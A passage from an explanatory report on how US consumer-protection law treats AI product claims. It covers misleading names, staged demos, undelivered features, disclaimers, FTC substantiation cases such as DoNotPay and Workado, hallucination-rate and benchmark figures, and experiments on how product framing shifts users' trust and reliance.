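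If the constitutional objection rests on free speech, it is stronger for "Autopilot" than for "Full Self-Driving". The US Supreme Court lets states ban commercial speech that is inherently misleading. But in *In re R.M.J.* (1982), a case about lawyers' advertising, the Court held that a state may not completely ban speech that is only potentially misleading if the advertiser could present the same information without deceiving anyone. Tesla could argue that "Autopilot" with a prominent explanation meets that test, but a name that is false on its face would not.

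Tesla has since gone further in Europe, where it wants regulators to approve the system. In October 2026 its European websites began calling it "Tesla Assisted Driving", while the US site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). The Dutch authority that approved a more restrictive version in April had said that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". The change suggests that Tesla can sell the product without the old name, which weakens any claim that the old name was needed to describe it.

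A name also reaches more buyers than other advertising does, which can matter in court. In a separate lawsuit, Tesla owners in California allege that the company misled them by stating on its website that cars sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court stopped them from suing as a class because too much depended on what each buyer had seen before paying. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case continues. Buyers who challenged a name printed on every order form could more easily show that they had all seen it. A regulator does not face this problem because it need not identify who read the page.

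### Demonstrations

In 1959 Colgate-Palmolive ran television commercials for its shaving cream, Rapid Shave. An announcer promised proof of the cream's moisturising power, and then someone spread it on what looked like sandpaper and shaved the surface clean in one stroke. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass with sand on it. Real sandpaper of that coarseness had to soak for about 80 minutes before it could be shaved.

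The case reached the Supreme Court as *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965). The Court assumed, for the sake of argument, that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper as the commercials showed. It still found the commercials deceptive, because Colgate had told viewers they were seeing proof when they were not. The Court compared this to citing a made-up independent test of a product that is in fact good. Advertisers could still use props for other purposes. For example, because ice cream melts under studio lights, a commercial may show people enjoying mashed potato instead, as long as the advertiser does not present it as evidence of the ice cream's texture or colour.

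Justice Harlan, joined by Justice Stewart, disagreed. He thought that what happened in the studio was irrelevant as long as the product would perform in the viewer's home as it did on the screen. The majority's rule seems better suited to AI, though it is fair to ask what a buyer has lost if the product does what the video shows. A customer can test a shaving cream in a minute, but someone choosing an AI system may have little evidence besides the demonstration, and a fake one deprives that person of this evidence even if the claim turns out to be true.

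In Google's December 2023 video "Hands-on with Gemini", its new AI model appeared to watch a person draw a duck and play rock, paper, scissors, and to comment aloud as it happened. Parmy Olson reported in Bloomberg that Google had given the model typed prompts and still images from the footage. Google's account of how it made the video includes a prompt for the hand gestures with a hint that they were part of a game. The video's description disclosed that Google had reduced delays and shortened the replies. In its defense, Google said that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what using Gemini could be like.

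Under the *Colgate* rule, it would not help Google if Gemini could have held the conversation live. The title and format invited viewers to believe they were watching a live conversation, but Google had used stills and typed text in place of live video and speech, much as the Colgate commercial used plexiglass in place of sandpaper. Google disclosed in the description that the replies had been sped up and shortened, but did not disclose the substitution. The argument against Google is not conclusive, though, because it aimed the video partly at developers, as an illustration, and had not yet put the most capable version of Gemini on sale. A regulator would still have to show that the video was likely to affect consumers' choices or actions.

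Most AI demonstrations involve mild editing, and whether an edit misleads depends on what the video is supposed to prove. Cutting a ten-second pause is harmless in a video about the quality of a written report, but in a video for a voice assistant it hides a delay that buyers would notice every day.

Choosing the best take is harder to classify, because every frame is real. Suppose a household robot folds a shirt successfully in 30% of its attempts. If the company films ten independent attempts, the chance of recording at least one success is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97%, even though the robot usually fails. *Colgate* does not directly cover this, since nobody used a mock-up, but viewers will probably assume they are seeing typical performance, and the net impression is false. A caption giving the number of attempts and successes would correct it.

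### Features that have not arrived

Apple announced a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence in June 2024, including a much more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri, and advertised them with the iPhone 16 that autumn. The phone went on sale without them. Apple released many of the features over the following months, but in March 2025 it postponed the main Siri upgrade until 2026. Apple withdrew a commercial in which the actor Bella Ramsey asked Siri for the name of someone met at a café a couple of months earlier, and Siri supplied it. The commercial demonstrated a function that no customer could use, so it would have failed even Justice Harlan's more lenient test.

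The NAD, the advertising industry's self-regulator, reviewed the words "Available Now" on Apple's website. The phrase was an unqualified banner above descriptions of several features, including the new Siri, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026). The official announcement, BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025), covers both express and implied claims. The banner's position implied that all the features were available, when only some were. A footnote gave more detail, but the NAD found it inadequate, according to *Apple drops ‘available now’ from Apple Intelligence page*. Apple disagreed with the findings about features that users already had by then, but followed the recommendation (MacRumors, 2025).

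Buyers had sued Apple in March 2025, alleging false advertising and unfair competition. Their lawyers wrote that Apple's advertisements had "saturated" the market, according to Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025). This kind of allegation helps show that everyone in the class saw the claim, which the Tesla owners later found difficult. The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026) reports that the buyers claimed to have paid more for their phones because of Apple's promises. On this theory, a buyer can suffer a loss even if the phone works well without the new Siri.

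Apple settled in May 2026 for $250 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the buyers had paid a premium or how large it was. The settlement covers roughly 36 million iPhones, according to The Next Web, and pays $25 to $95 for each phone claimed. If every owner claimed, the money would come to about $7 per phone. *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) reports that the buyers' lawyers now expect at least $61 per phone, which implies claims for no more than about four million phones. The approval a judge gave in July 2026, reported in *Apple Siri settlement* (Miller, 2026), was preliminary, and Sina's *苹果Siri AI集体诉讼和解案“最终批准听证会”定于明年2月* (2026) puts the final hearing in February 2027. Owners have until December 21, 2026 to file a claim.

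A company may lawfully announce a feature before it exists if it says clearly that the feature is not ready and has good grounds for any date it gives. "Coming next spring" is a forecast, which can turn out wrong without having been deceptive. "Available now" and "the system is designed to" describe the present, so buyers can hold the company to them as soon as it publishes them. The wording matters more when the company charges for an unfinished feature, because the customer has paid for something the company may never deliver.

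### When a disclaimer cures a claim

Companies accused of overclaiming often point to a warning somewhere else, in a manual, a footnote or the terms of service. Under the FTC's guidance on online advertising, *.com Disclosures* (2013), a disclosure can qualify a claim to prevent a misleading impression, but it cannot cure a false claim. The seller of the transcription tool could add "in quiet dictation; 81% on busy wards" directly beneath its 96% figure, and a reader would understand the two figures together. But adding "always check the notes" would not cure the claim that nurses can stop checking, because the warning contradicts the claim.

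The California DMV applied the same reasoning to Tesla. Tesla stated on its website that the features required active supervision and "do not make the vehicle autonomous". The department alleged that this disclaimer contradicted the names and claims it accompanied, that the contradiction was itself misleading, and that the disclaimer did not cure the violation.

A disclosure that is accurate and consistent with the claim can still fail because buyers don't notice it. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company posted cheques, usually for $3.50, to individuals and small businesses. The company disclosed in fine print on the back that cashing a cheque meant agreeing to pay a monthly fee for internet access. The appeals court held that the mailing was deceptive despite the truthful fine print. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 225,000 recipients the company billed ever logged on, which suggests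 hardly any of them knew they had bought the service. In its guidance, the FTC therefore tells advertisers to put a disclosure as close as possible to the claim it qualifies, and not to leave essential information behind a link.

Tesla's case is stronger than that, because it says buyers could not avoid its warnings. It may be helped by the distinction federal courts have drawn between false and ambiguous packaging under California consumer law. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), an appeals court held that shoppers misled by the front of a package need not check the ingredients list on the side. But in *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), a shampoo case, the same court said that if the front is merely ambiguous, the back label can settle what it means. On that approach, repeated warnings would not excuse "Full Self-Driving" but might excuse "Autopilot". These rulings are relevant because the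 DMV's accusation relies partly on one of the same statutes, though the state court hearing Tesla's suit does not have to follow them. Also, a shampoo bottle carries its label with it, whereas someone who borrows a Tesla may know the name of the feature without ever having seen the screens that its owner clicked through.

Terms of service are usually the least effective place to correct a claim. Customers seldom read them, and the standard warning that "outputs may contain errors" is too general to correct a specific figure. It is equally true of a text detector that is right 98% of the time and one that is right 53% of the time, so a customer who read it still couldn't tell which one was on sale.

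Contract terms can protect a seller more when the buyer is another business. If a hospital signs a contract stating that it has not relied on anything the salesman told it, many US courts will reject a later claim that the pitch misled it. A hospital's lawyers should therefore have the company's accuracy figure, and the conditions in which the company measured it, written into the contract before anyone signs. The no-reliance statement would not stop the FTC from acting on the same pitch, because the agency is not a party to the contract and does not have to prove reliance.

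## What evidence an accuracy claim needs

Substantiation is the duty to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. It applies to claims about software's error rate just as it applies to claims about a skin cream.

### The reasonable-basis rule

The rule comes from a case about television commercials for Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment sold by the drug company Pfizer. The commercials showed a tanned model applying the product and saying that it "anesthetizes nerves". According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the Duke Law Journal, Pfizer had tested the product's safety on animals and people before the campaign but had not tested its effectiveness on people. As evidence that it worked, the company relied on doctors' long use of the ingredients and on injections of one ingredient into guinea pigs, which show little about a product that people spread on their skin.

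The FTC's complaint accused Pfizer of falsely implying that well-controlled scientific tests supported the claim, but did not allege that the claim itself was false (Armstrong, 2021, *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s*). The commissioners rejected that theory and dismissed the case in July 1972, but they also announced a broader rule that a company violates Section 5 if it makes a performance claim without a reasonable basis. They argued on economic grounds that a manufacturer can test a product once for far less than it would cost thousands of buyers to test it separately, and that buyers shouldn't have to risk their money to find out whether it works. Cas Hobbs, who helped draft the opinion as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, recalls that it shifted the burden of proof in false advertising cases. The agency could now ask what evidence the advertiser had, instead of running its own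 trial.

In a policy statement attached to a 1984 decision, the FTC listed six factors that determine how much evidence a claim needs: the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of producing the evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable. For a transcription tool on a hospital ward, most of these support a demanding standard. A wrong dose in a patient's record could injure someone, speech researchers would expect a test with many speakers and real background noise, and recording a few hundred ward conversations costs little compared with building the model. The benefit of a true claim supports a lower standard, because a standard that no small company could afford to meet would keep useful information from buyers.

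A company that cites particular evidence must have at least that evidence. If an advertisement says "tests prove" a claim, the company must have tests that prove it. An accuracy figure such as 98.3% probably counts as citing evidence too, because it implies that someone measured the accuracy. The informed judgment of a company's engineers might support a claim that a tool is easy to use, but it can't support a specific accuracy figure.

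The Duke note argued that the factors were hard to apply, because an advertiser could weigh them all conscientiously and the FTC could still reach the opposite result. It also questioned whether Congress had intended the rule. When the Senate debated the ban on deceptive practices in the 1930s, one of the ban's authors said the FTC could ordinarily do nothing about a manufacturer who honestly believed his rayon was the best in the world. That objection is stronger for vague praise, which the law now mostly treats as puffery, than for a measured error rate.

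### False claims and unsupported claims

A claim is false if the product does not do what the advertiser says, and unsupported if the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it at the time. Suppose the seller of the transcription tool advertises 96% accuracy on wards without having tested the tool on one. If an investigator later measures 81%, the claim was both false and unsupported. If the investigator measures 97%, the claim was true, but the seller still broke the rule because it was guessing. A claim can also be supported but false, as when a seller runs a sound test, publishes the result, and learns a year later from a larger test that the figure was too high.

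The two charges also differ in which evidence counts. The FTC can use evidence from any date to decide whether a claim is false, but to decide whether it was unsupported, the agency looks at what the advertiser held before publication. It may consider later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, how good the earlier evidence was, or how broad an order to seek. The FTC says that a complaint is often inappropriate if later evidence proves the claim true. This partly answers the objection that the rule punishes truthful companies, though they still depend on the agency's restraint.

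The FTC brought both charges against DoNotPay, a subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". DoNotPay advertised "ironclad" demand letters and legal documents tailored to each customer's needs. Its website also displayed a quotation, attributed to the Los Angeles Times, saying that the robot's work was astonishingly similar to that of human lawyers. The FTC's *Complaint* traces the quotation to a high-school student's opinion piece on a section of the newspaper's site where young people post their own writing.

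According to the FTC, DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice, and it had no lawyers to do so. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault could give only a short phrase describing what had happened, and received a half-page letter demanding money. The FTC therefore alleged that the comparison with a human lawyer was "false or misleading or ... not substantiated", without having to decide how good a robot lawyer would need to be.

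The second count alleged only that the company's claims were false. DoNotPay had advertised that it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, and the FTC said it could not. The company had also advertised features that were unavailable. The agency could contradict these simple claims directly, but disproving the comparison with a lawyer would have required a panel of lawyers to grade the output.

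DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the final order of January 2025, the FTC required it to pay $193,000, notify its subscribers and stop comparing the service to a professional unless it had adequate evidence. The chief executive had told the State Bar of California in January 2022 that the company would drop the phrase "world's first robot lawyer", but according to the complaint the company was still using it in 2023.

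### Evidence for a different task

Workado, by contrast, had a test result. Its text detector ran on a free model that two Norwegian students, Sivesind and Winje, had built for a bachelor's thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Their thesis, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, reports 98.2% accuracy for a detector of this type, in a table that covers only the kind of text it was trained on. They also trained other detectors on Wikipedia articles, but Workado did not use one of those.

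Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, although the students who trained the model had used only ChatGPT to generate their training data. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that Workado neither built nor adjusted the model and never tested it on the marketing copy its customers submitted. The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and put those results online, but Workado relied only on the academic result.

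The best-known figure from the case, 53%, is the share of AI-written non-academic texts that the model caught (53.2%). When the students tested the model on a mixture of human and AI-written non-academic text, the best overall accuracy they measured was 74.5%. The FTC's news release gave 53% as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content and quoted an official who compared the product to a coin toss. The law firm note Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* repeated both. A coin toss would wrongly accuse half of all human writers, and nothing in the complaint suggests that the model did so. The complaint makes the coin comparison only for customers checking whether their own AI-written copy would be detected. The mistake does not excuse Workado, since 74.5% is also far below 98.3%, but it shows that even the agency that polices such claims can easily omit a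 qualification.

The FTC's final order requires Workado to have "competent and reliable evidence", which it defines as tests, research or other evidence that draws on professional expertise, has been produced and evaluated objectively by qualified people, and is of a kind the profession generally accepts as yielding accurate results. If professionals would expect scientific evidence, Workado must have it. DoNotPay's order has nearly the same definition, but Workado's also requires the evidence to be timely and the company to have it whenever it makes or repeats the claim. These additions suit software, because a test of last year's model might not support this year's advertisement.

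The order also lists the records that Workado must keep, and the list is a fair description of a good test. The company must be able to show:

- why it chose its method and its measure of accuracy
- where the test data came from, and how many examples of each kind it contained
- how it kept training data out of the test, since a model can score well on examples it has already seen
- why the test data suits the uses it expects customers to make of the product
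- the full results, including how often each kind of text was mistaken for the other.

Workado must also keep any test or complaint that casts doubt on a claim.

### What a true percentage leaves out

Buyers may need more than a well-supported accuracy figure. A teacher using a text detector, for example, wants to know how likely it is that a flagged essay was written by AI, and that depends on what share of the essays checked are AI-written.

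| Detector | AI essays flagged, of 100 | Human essays flagged, of 900 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 98% of the time on both kinds | 98 | 18 | 98 of 116 (84%) |
| Right 53% of the time on both kinds | 53 | 423 | 53 of 476 (11%) |
| Catches 53% of AI essays, clears 96% of human ones | 53 | 36 | 53 of 89 (60%) |

The first detector is 98% accurate, but about one in six of its accusations is against an innocent student. If AI had written only 10 of the essays, two thirds of the accusations would be wrong. The second row assumes the FTC's news release is accurate. The third is closer to what the complaint implies, if the complaint's two percentages come from the same test and the test contained equal numbers of human and AI texts. Correctly identifying 96% of the human texts and 53% of the AI texts would then give an overall accuracy of about 74.5%.

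The second and third detectors catch the same number of AI essays, but one wrongly flags almost twelve times as many human-written essays as the other. A seller therefore needs to report both error rates. The seller can't give one share of correct flags that holds for every buyer, because a school and a publisher will receive different proportions of AI-written text, but each buyer can calculate its own share from the two error rates and that proportion.

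A detector's measured accuracy also depends on the kind of AI text in the test. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) point out in *TSM-Bench* that existing tests of detectors mostly use generic requests, such as asking a model to write an article about a subject. Wikipedia's editors often use AI for narrower jobs, such as summarising, and the results look more like human writing. A detector's score on the generic test may therefore overstate how much AI text it would catch on Wikipedia.

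In a similar case, the FTC sued Evolv Technologies, which sells walk-through weapons scanners to schools, stadiums and other venues, in November 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*, the agency alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons. The company also claimed that they would ignore harmless items such as laptops and water bottles, and cut staffing costs by 70%. Government Technology reported that more than 800 schools in 40 states had installed the scanners.

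In October 2022 an Evolv scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to StateScoop. At that rate, a school with 1,000 students would stop about 500 every morning and need more staff to search their bags. Each of Evolv's claims might have been achievable alone, since a scanner can detect every weapon by stopping everyone or avoid false alarms by stopping no one, so a buyer needs the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same setting.

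Evolv had evidence that should have made it more careful. The BBC reported in November 2022 that a testing centre at the University of Southern Mississippi had found that the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. The published version of the centre's report did not include this result. When Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023, it told customers that some knives would still get through and that they might need extra staff.

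*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes the first count as alleging both false and unsubstantiated claims about the effectiveness of Evolv's scanner. In a passage quoted by EFF, the digital rights group, the FTC also called the difference between Evolv's "weapons detection" and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners detect only metal. Under the settlement, Evolv had to let certain schools cancel their contracts, and the FTC barred it from misrepresenting its test results or its use of AI, among other things. A company's description of its own tests is also a claim, and it can be false even when the tests took place.

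### Hallucination rates

Companies use "hallucination rate" to mean several different fractions. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment from their records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000. The attorney general of Texas alleged that such figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals, at least four of which were giving the product their patients' data in real time. Pieces settled in September 2024. It paid no penalty, denied wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate, so nobody has established the true rate.

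A severe error rate as low as one in 100,000 summaries is very hard to prove. If a company checks n summaries and finds no severe errors, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n, assuming that errors occur independently. The company would therefore need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Comparing them with the patients' records would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Software could do this faster, but the company would then need to know how often the software missed an error. It would also have to define "severe", because a narrower definition lowers the rate without making the summaries more accurate.

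Texas dealt with these problems mainly through disclosure. For five years, if Pieces advertises a measure of its product's performance, it must either explain what the measure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about the product's known limitations. These disclosures are more useful to a hospital than records that only a regulator will read.

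*Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, is the best-known independent test of such claims. The researchers put just over 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which had marketed their products as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations. They fixed their method in advance and graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's research assistant did so on about 33%. GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. The vendors could have defended a claim that their tools made fewer errors than a general chatbot.

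Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of the questions, but a lawyer comparing only those rates would have missed a large difference in reliability. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, so about one in five of its substantive answers contained a hallucination. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, so more than four in ten of its substantive answers contained one.

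These results are out of date because the companies have changed their products and the models behind them. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported scores of 74% to 78% for three legal research tools and ChatGPT on about 200 questions, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers. Vals AI did not test the LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters products, so its study can't show whether those tools improved. It does suggest that a seller can now honestly make strong claims about legal research, though still not the claim that a tool is "hallucination-free".

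The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses yet another fraction. It counts only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often the model guessed on them instead of declining to answer. "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59% at its highest setting, which does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, a rate of 59% on the other 200 means 118 wrong answers. A more cautious model that gets only 300 right, with a rate of 40%, gives 280 wrong answers. The first model is more likely to guess when it fails to answer correctly, but it gives fewer wrong answers to the same questions. A rival that advertised the "59% hallucination rate" without explaining this would be using a correct figure to give a false impression.

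### Benchmark scores in advertisements

Developers often support general claims about a model with its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. The score depends on both the model and the software around it, often called the setup. The setup determines what information the model receives, which tools it can use, how long it can run and what information is kept between steps.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. The test's organisers, ARC Prize, verified that score in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models; in the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, as quoted by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). Both figures are true. The difference matters most when a buyer compares products, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2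 scored 79% in the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" (November 2026). An advertisement that compared 100% with 79% would present OpenAI's model as the clear leader, although it scored lower than Anthropic's in the same setup.

Adapting the setup is not improper. A customer who builds similar software around the model may get similar results, so the higher score is more informative for that customer. The seller should say which setup produced the score and, in any comparison, use the same setup for both products or explain the difference. The higher score describes a product customers can't buy if they have no way to obtain the adapted setup.

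A larger problem is that a benchmark may have little to do with the advertised job. A hospital can't tell from an ARC-AGI-3 score whether a model will mishear a dose on a noisy ward. The reasonable-basis rule requires evidence for the claim the advertisement makes, so a high score on a reasoning test can support "scored 100% on this test in this setup" and not much more. A seller who puts that score beneath the words "ready for your ward" needs evidence of how the model performs on wards.

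### Who holds the evidence, and what a claim should state

The evidence is usually spread across the firms in the supply chain. The model developer has the results for each version and knows what data it used for training, so it knows whether that data included the test questions. The product builder can test the complete product. The reseller often has only its supplier's figures, regardless of who is responsible if they are false. After the sale, the hospital has the best evidence, because its nurses' corrections show how the tool performs on its own wards.

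A firm that changes the claim therefore needs evidence that supports the new version. The developer's quiet-room test may be enough to support its own description of the model. If the reseller tells hospitals that the same accuracy holds on wards, it should obtain the ward results or arrange a trial. Under the FTC's policy statement, advertising agencies must also have a reasonable basis for a claim before an advertisement runs, so an agency can't simply repeat what its client says.

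Buyers seldom see the evidence behind an accuracy claim. Since the 1980s the FTC has asked companies for their evidence privately, one at a time. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a requirement that Workado post a statement of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such requirement, although its definitions still refer to a provision on a "public statement". Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one of them also wanted Workado to publish its tools' effectiveness. The agency declined, replying that the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep records were enough. Those measures help investigators check a claim later, but they don't give customers any evidence to use when choosing a detector.

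A seller can do much of the work voluntarily by including six details in the claim itself.

| Detail | What it should tell the buyer | The transcription tool |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the system did in the test | Turned speech into text; nobody checked whether the notes were medically correct |
| Population | Whose data, and how varied | 150 recordings from busy wards; 2,000 recordings of one doctor in a quiet room |
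| Setup | Equipment, settings and any human help | The microphone and software that customers receive, with no human corrections |
| Error measure | What counts as an error, and out of what total | Wrong words out of all words, with drug names and doses reported separately |
| Model version | Which system produced the result | The version now on sale |
| Date | When the test took place | March 2026, repeated after each update |

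As the population row shows, all 2,000 recordings behind the 96% figure come from one doctor, so they provide very little evidence of how the tool handles other accents. A test of the same size, with ten recordings from each of 200 doctors, would support a claim about doctors in general much better.

An advertisement can fit most of the important ones among these six details in a sentence: "In March 2026, the current version got 81% of words right on busy wards and 96% when one doctor dictated in a quiet room." The rest can go in a document that the buyer can ask for before signing. If an advertisement aimed at wards has room for only one number, it should be the 81%.

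## How product framing changes users' trust and behaviour

A claim can be false and still have little effect on the people who read it. Researchers can measure the effect by giving people the same system under different descriptions. The reseller's pitch that ward nurses can stop checking the transcription tool's notes could change four things:

- expectation: how well a nurse thinks the tool will work before she uses it
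- stated trust: how much she says she trusts it
- reliance: whether she acts on its notes without checking them
- results: how many wrong words stay in patients' records.

A change in what users expect of a product need not change how much they trust it, how they use it or what results. A nurse may say she distrusts an AI tool that writes patient notes but sign its notes unread because she has eleven other patients. Another may trust it completely on a day when it makes no mistakes, so her trust adds no errors to the records. A study that measures only expectations therefore can't show what happens to patients' records.

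### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is observable behaviour. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured both among doctors, who each diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms with help from a simulated AI assistant. For each patient, the doctor chose a diagnosis, saw the assistant's choice, made a final decision, learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the assistant.

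The assistant was right about 71% of the time. When it was wrong and the doctor had first chosen a different diagnosis, the doctor switched to the assistant's diagnosis 26% of the time if trust was high, but only 8% if trust was lower. When the assistant was right and the doctor had first disagreed, doctors with low trust rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 40% otherwise. A marketer who undersells a good system can therefore also do harm.

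These figures don't show what effect an advertisement would have, because the researchers measured doctors' trust but did not manipulate it. Doctors who found the cases difficult may have both trusted the assistant more and deferred to it more. Each experimental condition also had only 20 doctors.

Reliance can also change while stated trust stays the same. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) asked non-experts to make decisions using a model's predictions, and varied how they reported the model's confidence. One version was calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence come true about 80% of the time. Another was also corrected for the ways people misjudge probabilities, as described in Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. People's decisions followed the model's predictions more closely with this correction, but calibration alone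 was not enough to produce the effect. The trust people reported in the model did not differ between versions. A company that surveyed its users about trust could therefore miss a change in their behaviour.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review experiments on AI advice and distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured whether users had doubted the answer first. In one experiment, people choosing between cars enjoyed searching with a language model more, even when their decisions were less accurate. Customer satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a seller's tool works, and a poor substitute for measuring doubt, checking or reliance.

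### The same system under different descriptions

Some companies sell computer mice as "AI-assisted" when the only AI feature is a button that opens a chatbot. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) tested the effect of such labels. They asked 28 students to click on targets of various sizes and distances with an ordinary office mouse. In one condition, they described the mouse as ordinary. In another, they said machine learning would predict and smooth the cursor's path. In the third, they said an AI would adjust the cursor using body signals from a sensor under the student's left hand. The sensor measured nothing, and the mouse worked the same way in all three conditions. The researchers staged a small setup error to make the story convincing, and when asked afterwards, no student reported suspecting the deception.

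Before each round, the students predicted their performance relative to the other rounds on a scale from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). The average was 3.61 for the ordinary mouse, 5.57 for the predictive AI and 5.64 for the body-signal version. Their actual performance barely changed. Throughput, which combines speed and accuracy, was 5.54, 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second respectively, and the error rates were 9.0%, 8.2% and 9.0%. The students' workload ratings did not differ reliably. Usability fell from 83 to 73 out of 100 in the body-signal condition, but the difference was not significant in the test suited to the data.

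With 28 participants, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed a small one. Nearly all the students studied technical subjects. The question about expectations asked them to compare the conditions, and after hearing that one mouse had AI and another did not, they may have felt obliged to rank the first one higher. Still, the study shows that a false label can raise expectations even of a device people use every day. In interviews, some students called the predictive mouse "smoother" and "faster", although their questionnaires after each round showed no reliable improvement.

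In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues told some participants that an AI would adapt word puzzles to them, based on either their mistakes or their webcam image, although no AI was involved. In experiments with 369 and 100 people, this description raised participants' expectations but did not significantly change their error rate. In the second experiment, participants also rated their own performance higher after supposedly receiving AI help.

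By contrast, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, found signs of a real change in performance. Their participants had to distinguish between letters and were told that an AI would adapt the interface in a way that either helped or hindered them, though again there was no AI. People performed somewhat better on average when they thought an AI was present, whichever description they had heard. In a statistical model, this advantage came from gathering more information. The results may differ from the mouse study's because people can take in more about a letter by concentrating harder, whereas years of practice leave little room to improve at moving a mouse.

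Language models are a harder case because the user's instructions affect the output. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment with 162 online workers in the United States. Each person used one of six GPT or Claude models, all now well behind the most capable models. A web page introduced the model, with scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants saw an accurate description, a third saw the page for a better model than the one they were using, and a third saw the page for a worse one. Everyone then used the model to create an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

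Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 in the undersold group. Using the model narrowed the gap but did not close it. The oversold group had used weaker models on average, so experience alone should have left it with the lower opinion. However, according to the paper's description of the procedure, participants completed the first survey before they saw the web page. If that order is correct, the page could not have caused the initial difference.

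The description made no significant difference to the quality of people's work, but a better model did improve it. Changes in people's ratings of the model depended on whether it had met their expectations and how confident they had become in working with it, rather than on the quality of their work. A company that advertises its customers' ratings may therefore be reporting the effect of its own earlier advertising.

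On the acronym task, people in the oversold group sent more messages, wrote shorter ones, and submitted acronyms closer to the model's wording. This looks like heavier reliance on the model, but part of the difference may come from which models people used. Nobody in the oversold group had one of the best models and nobody in the undersold group had one of the worst, so the oversold group may have had to ask again more often. The finding about quality is also open to question, because GPT-5 graded the work and its scores correlated only modestly with human raters' scores (about 0.30), although the raters agreed with each other no better.

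Morabito and colleagues explain why a product's description might matter more in other settings than in their tasks, where the model produced much of the work however the user felt about it. When a system gives advice, accepting a wrong answer makes the user's decision wrong, so a change in trust can quickly affect the result. A nurse deciding whether to check a note is in this kind of situation, so hospitals should not take reassurance from the finding that overselling did not reduce the quality of acronyms.

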